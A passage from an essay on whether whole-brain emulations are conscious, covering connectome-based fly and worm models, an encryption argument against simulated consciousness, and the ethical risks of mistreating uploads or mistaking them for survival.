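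Mineault also says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. No experiment has shown this, but people who deny that computers can have minds would agree. Most functionalists could agree too, because these models leave out so much of what a fly's brain computes.

### Why matching behavior is not enough

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers released what they called a digital sphinx. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports, they built a neural network from a worm's wiring diagram and got it to control the virtual body of a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't explain how a fly walks. With enough training, a network can reproduce an animal's behavior even when its wiring comes from a different species.

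Researchers can guard against this by recording what happens inside the animal and the model, and by checking that silencing a neuron affects both alike. Passing such tests would be good evidence that a model is an emulation, but it would not show that the emulation feels anything. Biological naturalists and supporters of integrated information theory can accept that a computer might pass them all while denying that it feels anything.

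Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, try to prove that behavior cannot determine experience. They rely on a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simple scheme, the reader divides a number by a secret key and takes an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. The number 10 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7, so it means 0 to someone with the key 5 and 1 to someone with the key 7.

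A whole file can be ambiguous in this way. One key decodes it into a video of someone asking the woman her name, and the other decodes it into a video of a cat playing with yarn. A program that simulates the woman runs once on the scrambled file. The first key decodes the result to show her giving her name, and the second decodes it to show her watching the cat. If two systems that behave alike always have the same experience, this single run would have to be both the experience of hearing the question and the experience of seeing the cat.

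Wegloop and Vach conclude that nobody can simulate consciousness, and that uploading would generally fail to reproduce a person's experience. The example of the scrambled program doesn't support conclusions that strong. It counts against the idea that behavior alone determines experience, which Bostrom and most functionalists already reject. They can say that experience depends on the steps inside the machine, and that the scrambled program's steps differ from those in the woman's brain. The problem would not arise for an upload that ran without encryption.

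### Two ways to be wrong about an upload

People may have to decide how to treat uploads before anyone knows whether they are conscious. One mistake would be to treat a conscious upload as a thing. Its owner could delete it, make it work without rest or test painkillers on it, and do the same to a million copies. An engineer could also cause suffering through carelessness. If the engineer left a conscious upload alone in an empty simulation for eight hours, running at a thousand times normal speed, it would experience eleven months of solitary confinement.

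People could mistake an unconscious upload for the survival of the person it copies. Current methods of mapping a brain at the level of synapses require cutting it into thin slices, so uploading this way would kill the person. If computation is not enough for a mind, the upload would not be conscious. The person's family might never find out, because the upload would still thank them for their help and say that it felt wonderful. Whether a conscious upload would be the same person, or a new person with the same memories, is a separate question.

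A person can be cautious both about hurting uploads and about being uploaded. Someone who gives computational sufficiency a probability of 50 percent has good reason not to hurt an upload, since there is an even chance that it can suffer. They also have good reason not to have their healthy brain sliced up for uploading, since there is an even chance that they would lose every remaining year of life. A patient with a week to live risks only that week and any chance that future doctors could have repaired the brain.
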